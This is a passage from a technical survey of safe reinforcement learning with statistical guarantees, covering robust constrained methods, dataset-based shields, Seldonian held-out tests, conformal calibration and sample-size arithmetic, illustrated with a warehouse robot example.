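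A policy that responds to past events can meet the limit in every fixed model but exceed it if the transition probabilities can also change from step to step in response to those events. Ganguly and Ghosh guard against this harsher case.

For trajectories of H steps, the algorithm needs a number of samples of the order

|S||A|H⁵/ε²

up to constants and logarithms. With this many, the worst-case expected total misses its safety threshold by at most ε with high probability. The reward is at most ε below that of any policy that meets the threshold on every possible trajectory. With H = 100, rewards of at most 1 per step and ε = 5, the formula gives 400 million samples for each state-action pair.

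The formula applies to total variation sets, where a worst-case model can send the agent to any state. Often no policy can meet the threshold from every such state, and the reward guarantee is then vacuous. Kullback-Leibler sets avoid this problem but multiply the number of samples required by 1/(β²ζ²), where ζ is the smallest non-zero transition probability. If the rarest transition is an accident with a probability of one in 1,000, the factor 1/ζ² alone is one million.

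The result also does not apply to a fixed dataset because, like Lu and Yi's certificates, it requires fresh samples from every state-action pair. Ganguly and Ghosh call removing this requirement highly nontrivial. The theorem also takes the radius β as an input and provides no method for choosing it.

### Two reasons for a set, and two ways to size it

An uncertainty set meant to account for limited data should shrink as records accumulate, and shrink fastest for the actions recorded most often. If the set is meant to cover possible differences between the recorded and deployed environments, its size has to be chosen using information from outside the data.

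*Robust Regularized Policy Iteration under Transition Uncertainty* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) builds a set of the first kind for offline learning without a safety limit. The method trains several models on the same data and, for each backup, uses the one with the lowest predicted value. The models disagree more where data are scarce, so the set widens there automatically. On medium-quality recordings of a simulated hopping robot, the method's normalised score was 109.4, against 61.9 for a standard pessimistic algorithm. But, as with PROCO, nothing guarantees that the true environment lies among the learned models.

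*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (Panaganti, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the second kind. All the data come from one environment, and the designer picks β according to how much change the policy should withstand. There are no data from the other models in the set, but for total variation sets, the worst-case average over next states can be computed from only the recorded environment's average and the value of the worst state. The algorithm can estimate that average from the records. The data must cover what every policy visits in the recorded environment, but not what it visits in the others. This method also handles only reward.

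If both reasons apply, the radii add. Suppose the estimated transition probabilities are within 0.03 of the recorded environment's in total variation, and the deployed environment's are within 0.05 of the recorded environment's. A radius of 0.08 around the estimate then covers the deployed environment. More recorded data can bring the 0.03 close to zero, but estimating the 0.05 requires other information, such as traffic counts during the planned night shift or the differences between existing sites.

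Wan and colleagues argue that worst-case methods produce overly conservative policies and are hard to compute. They instead train a network to weight several levels of disturbance, from mild to severe, and use those weights to combine the predicted values. They prove that this is equivalent to a robust CMDP, but only if the weighting already includes the worst models for reward and for cost, which a trained network may not achieve.

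### Tests with the wrong model

The clearest demonstration of robust constraints is a small grid-world experiment in which Ma and colleagues trained two algorithms without slipping and tested them on a slippery surface. A short path to the target ran close to forbidden squares, and a longer one kept away from them. The non-robust algorithm learned the short path, which is harmless if every step goes as intended, while RRPO, the robust algorithm, learned the longer one.

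*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) extends the trust-region approach of CPO to uncertainty sets. In each update, the algorithm first searches for the model in which the current policy earns the least reward, and improves the policy in that model by a limited step. It then searches for the model that is worst for the constraint and moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the constraint in that model. The method can use neural networks for the policy and the worst-case model.

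The table shows which algorithms met the constraint on three small problems. PCPO, the projection-based variant of CPO, has a constraint but assumes a single model. Robust value iteration uses the uncertainty set but maximises only reward.

| Problem | Robust and constrained | PCPO | Robust value iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler | Met | Violated | Violated |
| N-chain | Met | Met | Met |
| Frozen Lake | Met | Violated | Violated |

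On the gambler problem, the robust constrained method earned almost as much reward as robust value iteration, so meeting the constraint reduced its reward only slightly. On N-chain, the constraint was easy to meet, and robustness improved only the reward. Sun and colleagues also tested a larger navigation task with random disturbances, where their policy met the constraint and earned much more reward than CPO and PCPO.

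These results come from training in simulators with an uncertainty set that the designer supplied, and each baseline lacked one of the two features under test. They show that a constraint met in one model can fail in a nearby one, but not how to choose an uncertainty set for a real machine. The theoretical bound on violations is even looser than CPO's. With two actions, γ = 0.99 and a trust region of 0.01, it allows a shortfall of at least 300,000 in a total that cannot exceed 100.

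### From a set of models to a confidence level

Suppose a set of models built from data contains the true model with confidence 1−δ, and the chosen policy's worst-case cost over the set is at most the limit d. Whenever the set contains the true model, the policy's true cost is also at most d, so the policy meets the limit with confidence 1−δ. Grand-Clément gives the same argument for reward. Like Lu and Yi's certificates, the guarantee still holds when the policy is chosen after seeing the data.

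The guarantee can also hold when the set misses the true model, since all that matters is whether this one policy exceeds the limit. A more direct approach is the *percentile criterion*, which Erick Delage and Shie Mannor studied in 2010. It starts from a prior distribution over models and updates it with the data to obtain a posterior distribution. The aim is to find the policy with the highest reward level that it reaches with posterior probability 1−δ. A safety limit can take the same form:

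P(C(π,P) ≤ d | data) ≥ 1−δ

Unlike in a chance constraint, the random quantity here is the model P and not the trajectory.

A designer can satisfy the criterion by solving a robust CMDP over a *credible region*, a set of models with posterior probability 1−δ. Such a region is usually larger than necessary. Suppose the cost of a route is the sum of 100 uncertain quantities with independent normal errors, each with standard deviation σ. If the region is a box whose upper limits must all hold with 95% probability, the union bound puts each limit 3.29σ above its estimate, which adds 329σ to the total. But the errors partly cancel in the sum, so its standard deviation is only 10σ and a margin of 16.4σ is enough. The box's margin is 20 times as large as needed because it protects against all 100 quantities reaching their upper limits at once.

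When a policy is chosen after seeing the data, the smaller margin is valid only if the prior is sound. Without a prior, a margin calculated for a single policy does not account for how the selection tends to favor policies whose cost is underestimated from the data.

### A shield built from a dataset

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen combine a set of models with a limit on the probability of harm, using only recorded data. A *shield* is a filter that removes dangerous actions before the policy chooses. Existing shields needed a model of the environment, but this one uses intervals instead.

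The designer specifies which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The procedure has three steps:

1. Put an interval around each estimated transition probability. If the data contain N records of a state-action pair, Hoeffding's inequality gives a half-width of √(ln(2/δ′)/(2N)), where δ′ is δ divided by the number of possible transitions. With confidence 1−δ, all intervals contain the true probabilities at once.
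2. Calculate the worst-case *reach-avoid probability*, the probability of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe state. It is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe ones. For every other state-action pair, a robust Bellman backup finds the lowest value that the intervals allow, assuming that the robot takes the safest actions afterwards.
3. Allow an action only if its worst-case reach-avoid probability is above 1−θ, where θ is the tolerated risk.

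Suppose an action leads to a target with an estimated probability of 80%, to an unsafe state with 5%, and otherwise to a state from which the robot reaches a target 90% of the time. The estimated reach-avoid probability is 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.935. If every interval has a half-width of 0.1, then in the worst case a probability of 0.1 shifts from the target to the unsafe state, which lowers the reach-avoid probability to 0.835. The shield allows the action at θ = 0.2 but blocks it at θ = 0.1, even though the estimated probability would pass.

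The intervals are wide. For an 8 × 8 grid with four actions and three possible outcomes per action, which has 768 transitions, the half-width at 90% confidence is 0.22 with 100 records of a state-action pair and 0.07 with 1,000. With 100 records, an action that could lead straight to an unsafe state therefore fails at θ = 0.2 even if it never led there in the data. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity and say that other methods may give tighter intervals.

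The shield then restricts an existing offline method, *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping* (SPIBB). Here "safe" means only that the new policy is unlikely to earn much less than the behaviour policy. SPIBB copies the behaviour policy's probability for any action with few records and gives the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated value. Suppose the drivers chose actions A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, C has few records, and B has the highest estimated value. SPIBB keeps C at 20% and raises B to 80%, so if C is dangerous, the new policy still takes it 20% of the time. The shielded version first removes C and splits its 20% equally between A and B, then chooses B every time.

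The guarantee is a chance constraint on outcomes with tolerance θ. It holds in every model within the intervals, with confidence 1−δ over the dataset. But it applies to each action separately and does not account for risks the robot has already taken. At θ = 0.2, the shield allows an action with a 10% chance of an accident if the robot could continue safely afterwards. A policy that takes ten such actions in a row has an accident on 65% of trajectories, even though the shield allows each action. Lu and Yi's certificates avoid this problem by bounding the violation probability of the whole policy.

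Galesloot and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded versions of SPIBB and a second algorithm on randomly generated problems, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The shielded versions generally did better with small datasets, but this advantage mostly disappeared as the datasets grew. In the maze, the ten worst shielded runs averaged a higher reward than the unshielded runs did overall, at every dataset size. On the frozen lake with little data, the shielded policies avoided the holes but did not reach the goal, which the reach-avoid condition also requires.

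The experiments measured safety only through reward. A negative average reward means that a policy sometimes enters unsafe states, but a policy with a positive average may enter them too, so the results do not show whether the risk stayed below θ. With very small datasets, the intervals may also leave some states with no action that passes. The shield then allows the action closest to the threshold and any that are nearly as good, and the formal guarantee no longer applies. In these cases, the practical benefit probably comes from information about where the hazards are.

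That knowledge is the method's strongest assumption. If the designer lists a collision as a possible outcome, the intervals allow it a nonzero probability even when the data contain no collisions, whereas a cost critic trained on the same data would not account for one. But any possible transition the designer omits has probability zero in every model in the set, and more data of the same kind will not widen the set to include it.

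## Testing a finished policy on held-out data

The shield's guarantee depends on the designer's list of possible transitions, and most of the other guarantees depend on assumptions about critics, models or optimisation. An operator can avoid many of these assumptions by training a policy with any method and then testing it on records not used in training.

### A test that can refuse

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned this idea into a general scheme. They call such algorithms *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user defines a harm measure g, which is positive when a policy is unacceptable, such as its average cost minus the limit d. The algorithm must then satisfy

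P(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1−δ

where the only random quantity is the dataset. A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train one candidate policy that seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's average cost that holds with confidence 1−δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most d. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

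A refusal counts as safe because the operator can keep the existing policy. An algorithm that always refuses therefore meets the definition, so a low failure rate means little without the refusal rate.

Suppose the candidate always uses the warehouse aisle, and the held-out data contain 50 aisle trips with one collision, so the average cost is 1. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of c_max × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where c_max is the highest possible cost, here 50, and n is the number of trips. At δ = 0.05 the upper bound is 9.7, which is above the limit of 3, so the candidate fails. It would need about 940 trips with the same average to pass.

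Student's t-test gives a much smaller margin, but it assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "quasi-Seldonian" if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions like this one. The assumption can fail badly when accidents are rare. At a 2% collision rate, 36% of samples of 50 aisle trips contain no collision. In those samples, the average cost and the standard deviation are both zero, so the upper bound is zero too. A policy with this collision rate and an average cost of 1, twice the limit of 0.5, would therefore pass the test in 36% of datasets, when it should pass in at most 5%.

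Thomas and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning version on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where the policy sets the insulin dose before each meal. The constraint was that low blood sugar must not be more prevalent under a new policy than under the initial one. In 200 trials, the algorithm never returned a policy that broke this constraint, and it found improvements with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm often returned policies that made low blood sugar more prevalent, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar. But the guarantee is only relative to the initial policy, which may be dangerous.

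### Testing a policy without running it

The held-out records come from the behaviour policy, not the candidate policy. Importance sampling can reweight them to evaluate the candidate, but when a trajectory contains many decisions, the weights make confidence bounds very loose.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, measured the problem on a simulated car that has to climb a hill in 20 steps. They scaled the total reward to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible weighted reward was about 2.5 billion, but the largest among 100,000 trajectories was only 316 and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to the largest possible value, so the 95% lower bound on average reward was −5,831,000.

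They cap every weighted reward at a threshold. Capping can't raise the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They use a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the bound. For the car, a threshold of about 100 worked best and the lower bound rose to 0.154.

Applying the same cap directly to costs is unsafe, because it would make the average cost look lower. The designer can instead find a lower bound on the savings, meaning the highest possible cost minus the actual cost. This also errs on the side of caution when actions are missing from the data, because the importance-weighted savings are then too low on average, as if the unrecorded behaviour had incurred the highest possible cost.

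The more the new policy differs from the behaviour policy, the faster the bound loosens as the horizon grows. Suppose the behaviour policy chose between two actions with equal probability at every step, and the new policy takes the first action 55% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.1 or 0.9. After 100 steps, the largest possible weight is 13,781, but the variance of the weights is only 1.7. If the new policy instead takes the first action 90% of the time, the variance is about 20,000 after 20 steps. The number of trajectories needed for a given precision grows roughly in proportion to this variance, so over long horizons a policy can pass the test if it differs slightly from the behaviour policy, but rarely if it differs a lot.

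Confirming a small improvement can take a lot of data when the signal is sparse. In a simulator of online advertising, Thomas and colleagues compared a policy that earned 0.0765 clicks per 20-step trajectory with one that earned 0.086. They needed two million trajectories to establish with 95% confidence that the second was better. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reduces the amount of data needed by resampling the data and fitting a model of the environment to each sample. Its bounds are only approximate because they depend on the accuracy of the models.

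### Why the test allows one candidate

The confidence level applies to a single test. If an engineer tests 20 unsafe policies, each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The chance of accepting an unsafe policy also rises if the engineer responds to "no solution found" by changing a setting and testing again on the same records.

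One remedy is to divide δ by the number of candidates. For 20 candidates at δ = 0.05, this widens Hoeffding's margin by 41%. Another is to test the candidates in an order fixed in advance, usually from most to least cautious, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full δ, because the procedure can return an unsafe policy only if the first unsafe policy in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ. Bounds that hold for every policy at once, such as those behind the dataset-based shield, also remain valid however the policy is chosen.

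### A high-confidence limit for language models

Language models are easier to test in that they don't require importance weights. An operator can have the finished model answer held-out prompts and score the answers before any user sees them.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the Seldonian scheme in this way. Their method, HC-RLHF, starts with pairs of responses labelled for helpfulness and, separately, for harmfulness. It trains a reward model to predict which response is more helpful and a cost model to predict which is more harmful. It then fine-tunes the language model to earn reward while keeping

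average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ

where τ is the permitted average. The factor K is deliberately larger than the final test requires, because training compares many versions of the model on the same prompts. A t-test on held-out prompts then decides whether to return the model.

The main experiment used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, training sets of 1,000 examples, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. In 30 trials, every candidate passed the test and none was unsafe on a large separate dataset. If the trials had been independent, 30 without a failure would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the permitted 10%. But they resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. Because every candidate passed, the trials also left the option to refuse untested.

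In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used a model with three billion parameters, 72,000 training examples and 4,000 held-out ones. HC-RLHF met the constraint at all five values of τ, from 0 down to −12. Safe RLHF, an earlier method with a constraint on average cost but no test, failed at −9 and −12. They ran only one trial per value. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts, and rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

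The guarantee covers only the cost model's average score, and the zero point of that score is questionable because HC-RLHF trains the cost model only on comparisons. Adding 5 to every score would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so an average below zero doesn't by itself mean that the answers are harmless.

### Calibration by rank

*Conformal calibration* uses the ranks of costs instead of assumptions about their distribution. Suppose the costs of 99 past trips and the next trip are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 trips is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the next trip's cost is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, so there is a 95% chance that it is no higher than the 95th lowest of the 99 recorded costs.

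The same argument works for any score, such as the amount by which a cost critic underestimated the true cost. If the critic underestimated the cost by at most 4 on 95 of 99 calibration trajectories, its next prediction plus 4 has a 95% chance of being an upper bound on the true cost. The calibration trajectories must not be part of the critic's training data, because its errors on that data would be unusually small.

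The 95% coverage is an average over calibration sets. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the distribution of coverage across those sets, which implies that 44% of sets of 99 trips produce a bound that covers less than 95% of future trips. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the bound covers at least 95% of future trips needs to use the 98th lowest cost as the bound instead of the 95th.

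A method can have "conformal" in its name without providing a safety guarantee. For example, *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses a conformal threshold only to rescale uncertainty estimates while training an offline algorithm.

### Certifying the training data

*Certified Safety Curation*, from September 2026, applies a statistical test to the data that a policy will imitate. The method is for operators who cannot write down a cost function but can judge which of two short clips looks safer. It learns a safety score for states from these comparisons and ranks each recorded trajectory by its average score.

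The operator then labels 200 randomly chosen trajectories by whether their total cost exceeded the budget. The method first uses these labels to test whether at most a share α of the safest-looking 15% of all trajectories are over budget. If this selection passes, the method tests larger and larger selections, up to 70% of the data, and keeps the last one before the first failure. The method then trains a policy to imitate the selected trajectories.

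About 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories fall within the first selection. With *Certified Safety Curation*'s main settings, α = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the selection passes if at most about four of the 30 are over budget. At α = 0.05, it would fail even if all 30 were within budget, because a selection with 5% of its trajectories over budget would produce that result 21% of the time, more than the 10% that δ allows. This is why the method certified nothing at that level in the experiments.

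At α = 0.25, the method issued certificates for four of 15 benchmark tasks. The final policies met the cost budget on 12 tasks, including eight for which the method had returned a cautious selection without a certificate. Imitating all the truly safe trajectories also met the budget on 12 tasks, but that requires a label for every trajectory. The certified selections can also improve other methods. The Constrained Decision Transformer exceeded the budget by nearly 50% on two navigation tasks when trained on all the data, but met it in every run when trained on the certified selections.

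The certificate does not cover the behaviour of a policy trained to imitate the selected trajectories. On a swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were over budget, but the policy's average cost was 58.9 against a budget of 20. Imitation errors can lead a policy into states that the selected trajectories never visited.

The certificate's 10% error rate, δ, limits how often the method both issues a certificate and is wrong, not the share of issued certificates that are wrong. On one walking task, the method issued a certificate in under 1% of repeated draws of the 200 labels, and every one of those certificates was wrong. *Certified Safety Curation* therefore recommends reporting an estimate of how often the method issues a certificate. Dividing δ by this estimate gives an approximate upper limit on the share of issued certificates that are wrong.

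### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a policy already known to be safe enough and a new one that earns more reward. They combine the two by giving each action a probability proportional to

min(π_new(a|s), β × π_safe(a|s))

A very small β gives the safe policy, and a very large β gives the new policy. If the safe policy uses the warehouse aisle on 10% of trips and the new policy uses it on 90%, then β = 0.5 produces a policy that uses it on a third of trips, and β = 1 produces one that uses it on half.

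To choose β, the method reweights the safe policy's records to represent each combined policy. It also adds an imaginary record with the worst possible loss and the largest weight, to allow for the unknown next outcome. It increases β until the weighted average loss would exceed the tolerance.

Suppose the safe policy made 1,000 trips, 100 of them through the aisle, and two of those 100 ended in collisions. The operator tolerates collisions on 1% of trips. At β = 1, the adjusted collision rate is 1.5%, which is too high. At β = 0.5, it is just under 1%, so the robot uses the aisle on a third of its trips and has a true collision rate of 0.67%. If the 100 aisle trips had included no collisions, as happens in 13% of datasets, the method would have accepted the new policy in full, with a true collision rate of 1.8%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the average collision rate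 over datasets. In this example, that average is about 0.8%.

The theorem adds to the tolerance an allowance that grows with how much the chosen β would change if one record were replaced. It also assumes exact weights, but the experiments had to approximate them. In a simulated molecule-design task, more than 80% of the proposed sequences were infeasible without control. The method kept the infeasible share near the chosen tolerance. With tolerances above 60%, it found slightly better sequences than the uncontrolled policy, probably because it wasted fewer attempts.

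Prinster and colleagues assume that the policy does not affect which situations it faces. This is reasonable for a chatbot answering separate questions, but a robot's actions affect its later states. The method could treat a whole trajectory as one action, but then the probability ratios multiply over its steps, as in off-policy evaluation.

### From sampled conditions to a chance constraint

The *scenario approach* turns a worst-case requirement over random samples into a chance constraint. Suppose an engineer draws 459 combinations of load, floor friction and speed, and sets the robot's following distance to the smallest value that prevents a collision in all of them. By the same rank argument, the engineer can be 99% confident that this distance is sufficient in at least 99% of new conditions from the same distribution, which is a chance constraint with α = 0.01 and δ = 0.01.

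A design with more adjustable quantities needs more samples, because it can fit the sampled cases more closely. For convex problems with ten adjustable quantities, the same guarantee requires about 1,900 samples. This result does not extend to a neural network with millions of weights. The engineer can still test a finished network on fresh samples, and 459 are again enough if none of them violates the constraint.

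The samples can also be environment models. If a finished policy meets its expected-cost limit in all 459 models drawn from a probability distribution, it meets the limit in at least 99% of that distribution with 99% confidence. This is much weaker than a worst-case guarantee over models, because the remaining 1% could include the true environment.

The table shows what each guarantee limits and which random draws its probability covers.

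| Method | What the guarantee limits | Random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Seldonian test | The average cost of one policy | The dataset |
| Conformal bound on cost | The cost of the next trajectory | The calibration trajectories and the next one |
| Certified Safety Curation | The share of "over budget" labels in a training set | Which trajectories the operator labels |
| Conformal Policy Control | The deployed policy's average loss per decision | The dataset and the next decision |
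| Scenario approach | The share of new conditions that violate a constraint | The sampled conditions |

### When the new policy breaks exchangeability

Certified Safety Curation only requires that the trajectories to be labeled are chosen at random, because its certificate concerns a fixed dataset. The other methods in the table need test data that represents deployment, either directly or after reweighting. A new policy can violate this condition even if the environment stays the same. For example, trip costs from 99 cautious drivers who never braked late give no valid bound on the costs of a policy that drives twice as fast.

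The calibration itself can cause the change. Tabbara and colleagues simulated a car that overtakes another vehicle while a third approaches. A safety filter switches to a learned emergency policy when the predicted safety of the next state, minus a conformal margin, is zero or less. The calibration data came from a filter without the margin. Adding the margin makes the filter switch earlier, in states where the emergency policy has had little training. With the largest margin among five such filters, the car collided or left the road in 22% of 50 trials, compared with 2% for the smallest margin. A large margin is also a sign that the critic predicts safety poorly, so early switching may not be the only cause of the higher failure rate.

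Tabbara and colleagues acknowledge that the calibrated filter can break the exchangeability assumption, so they run the finished system from fresh starting states and count the safety violations. This restores a valid guarantee for whole trajectories, but it requires many runs, either in a simulator or in real trials. The five filters combined had two violations in 50 runs, which shows with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 12%.

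Reweighting can correct for a known change in action probabilities without new trials. According to Prinster and colleagues, earlier conformal methods did this for a fixed policy, but using their output to choose a policy invalidated the guarantee. Conformal Policy Control avoids this by making the choice of β part of the calibration. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) uses weights for one-time treatment decisions, where some groups in the data were more likely to be treated than others. The method limits the probability that the next person receives a treatment that leaves them worse off than no treatment. Each person gets only one decision, so the weights do not multiply over time.

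These weights correct for the policy's choices but not for a changed environment. If the warehouse adds a night shift, the operator has to collect new calibration data or accept a weaker guarantee. Users of a language model can cause such a change on purpose. The guarantee from Chittepu and colleagues assumes that the mix of prompts stays the same, but they note that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

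## What each criterion costs in reward and in data

A held-out test checks a policy against a limit chosen beforehand. The limit determines how much reward the robot can earn and how much data the test needs. We can calculate both for the warehouse with simple arithmetic.

### With the true collision rate

If the robot takes the busy aisle on a share x of its trips, it earns 6 + 4x on average. Its average cost is x, and it has a collision on a share 0.02x of trips. When the operator knows these figures, each criterion simply sets a maximum for x:

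- An expected-cost limit of 0.5 allows the aisle on half the trips, and the robot earns 8.
- A chance constraint with α = 0.001, where a trip that costs more than 20 is a violation, allows it on 5% of trips. The robot earns 6.2.
- A rule that no trip may ever violate the condition forbids the aisle, and the robot earns 6.
- An expected-cost limit of 0.5 that must hold for any collision rate up to 4% allows the aisle on a quarter of trips. The robot earns 7.

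The first two results differ only because the operator chose limits that allow different collision rates. Each collision has a cost of 50, so an expected-cost limit of 0.5 allows one collision per 100 trips, the same as a chance constraint with α = 0.01.

The two criteria can allow different policies when costs vary in size. Suppose the warehouse also has a rough aisle, where wear from the uneven floor costs exactly 1 on every trip. Its reward of 10 and its average cost are the same as the busy aisle's, so an expected-cost limit of 0.5 allows either aisle on half the trips. But no trip through the rough aisle costs more than 20, so the chance constraint and the rule against any violation both allow it every time. The robot then earns 10 under these two criteria, which sound stricter, and 8 under the expected-cost limit.

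The cost threshold that defines a violation can matter more than the tolerance α. If the operator counts any trip that costs more than 0.5 as a violation, the rough aisle becomes the more restricted one. At α = 0.001, the robot may use it on only 0.1% of trips but can still use the busy aisle on 5%.

### After 50 trips without a collision

Now suppose the operator doesn't know the collision rate and has records of 50 trips through the busy aisle, none with a collision. If the true rate is 2%, 36% of 50-trip datasets contain no collisions. The estimated collision rate, average cost and probability of a violation are all zero, so every criterion, including the one that forbids all violations, allows the aisle on every trip. The robot's true average cost is then twice the limit of 0.5, and it has 20 times as many collisions as α = 0.001 permits.

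An upper confidence bound prevents this. The exact 95% bound is the collision rate p at which 50 trips would still have a 5% chance of passing without a collision:

(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 5.8%

At α = 0.01, the operator can allow the aisle on about 17% of trips (0.01/0.058), and the robot earns 6.7. Its true collision rate is 0.34%, about a third of the 1% tolerance.

The choice of formula also affects the reward. A two-sided Hoeffding interval, the kind Galesloot and colleagues used for their shield, has a half-width of 19.2 percentage points for 50 trips. With this interval, the robot can use the aisle on only 5% of trips and earns 6.2. Hoeffding's inequality is looser mainly because its interval does not narrow when the observed rate is close to zero.

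With more records, the robot recovers some of the lost reward. With 1,000 aisle trips and 20 collisions, the exact bound is 2.9% and the robot earns 7.4. With 10,000 trips and 200 collisions, it earns 7.8, close to the 8 it would earn if the operator knew the true rate. More records make no difference under the rule against any violation, because the upper bound never reaches zero.

These bounds assume independent trips. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a continuous run. In the extreme case, if the 50 trips came from five shifts and all trips in a shift had to end the same way, they would contain no more information than five independent trips, and the upper bound would be 45%.

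### How many trials a tolerance requires

The same calculation gives the number of violation-free trials that establish a violation rate of at most α with 95% confidence:

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − α), rounded up, or roughly 3/α

This is 299 trials for α = 0.01, 2,995 for α = 0.001 and about 3 million for one in a million.

A good policy can easily fail such a test. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a violation, and even one with a rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance. The tester can allow some failures in exchange for more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests finished policies without access to their internals, reports that showing a failure rate of at most 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 runs if none fails, 77 if one fails, 306 if ten fail and 2,275 if 100 fail.

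*CORE-RL* suggests adding runs as long as a policy still has a chance of passing, but its counts are valid only if the tester fixes the number of runs in advance. If the tester checks after 45, 77 and 105 runs and accepts the policy with at most zero, one or two failures respectively, a policy that fails 5% of the time would pass at least one check 18% of the time, instead of the intended 10%. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) avoids this problem by using somewhat wider confidence bounds that remain valid whenever the tester stops.

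Policies with violation rates just below the tolerance need the most data to certify. At a tolerance of α = 0.01 and 95% confidence, a policy with a true violation rate of 0.5% needs about 2,000 trials for an 80% chance of passing. At 0.9%, it needs about 60,000. Lu and Yi's sample bound includes a 1/ρ² term for the same reason, where ρ is the distance between the policy's violation probability and the tolerance. An operator with little data therefore has to aim for a violation rate well below the tolerance, which usually means less reward.

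An average cost can take more data to certify than a violation rate. In 10,000 runs of one navigation policy, *CORE-RL* reports a failure rate of 2.9%, with an upper bound of 3.3%, and an average cost of 29.3, with an upper bound of 44.3. The cost bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range of possible costs. That range was about 1,000, although at most 3% of the runs could have had a cost that high. The range also matters in Lu and Yi's analysis. An error in the transition model changes a violation probability by at most the total variation distance between the true and modelled trajectories, but for a discounted total that distance is multiplied by the range of possible totals. If the highest possible cost is unknown, no number of runs gives an upper bound on the average cost without further assumptions, whereas a chance constraint only requires a record of whether each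 run exceeded the threshold.

### Why data alone cannot establish zero

Suppose a robot completes a million trips without a collision. If its true collision rate were one in ten million trips, it would still have a 90% chance of producing this record. Any procedure that rules out collisions based on such a record would therefore be wrong 90% of the time for a robot with that collision rate. A longer record has the same problem at a lower collision rate.

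Safety engineers have known for decades that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that the available methods could not confirm the reliability some software needs. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises this difficulty. Ray and Thakkar calculate that demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure.

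A claim of zero violations therefore needs an assumption that excludes some outcomes altogether:

- **Known physics.** If a robot's top speed and brakes guarantee that it can stop within 2 metres, it cannot hit a stationary shelf when it starts braking more than 2 metres away.
- **Bounded disturbances.** If speed governors keep forklifts below 3 metres per second and the robot needs 2 seconds to cross a junction, it can cross safely whenever no forklift is within 6 metres.
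- **Smoothness.** Suppose a robot moving at 1 metre per second stops 0.5 metres before a line, and each additional metre per second moves the stopping point by at most 2 metres. If the same speed always gives the same result, this one test covers every speed from 1 to 1.25 metres per second.

Data can refute these assumptions but cannot prove them. The first is false if the robot brakes more slowly on even one wet floor. Relying on smoothness also requires many more tests when many variables matter, because testing every combination of ten values for each of six variables takes a million tests.

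Methods that learn from data that contains no violations also use information from outside the dataset. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* uses a written description of the unsafe states, while the method of Galesloot and colleagues needs a list of the possible transitions.

Bounds on disturbances can also lower reward unnecessarily. Some motion planners require that the possible positions of the robot and an obstacle never overlap. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) argues that this ignores how likely each position is. Its planner instead limits the worst-case collision probability, and becomes less conservative with more samples.

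A proof can also reduce the amount of testing needed. Ray and Thakkar consider a program for which a proof rules out failure on all but a small share w of its inputs. The tester then only has to run the program on the remaining inputs, which reduces the number of runs by a factor of 1/w. If the remainder is one input in 1,000, certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes three million runs instead of three billion. But the tester has to know how often each kind of input occurs in use, and the result is no longer valid if the unproved cases become more common, for example during a night shift.

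### Rewards lost in experiments

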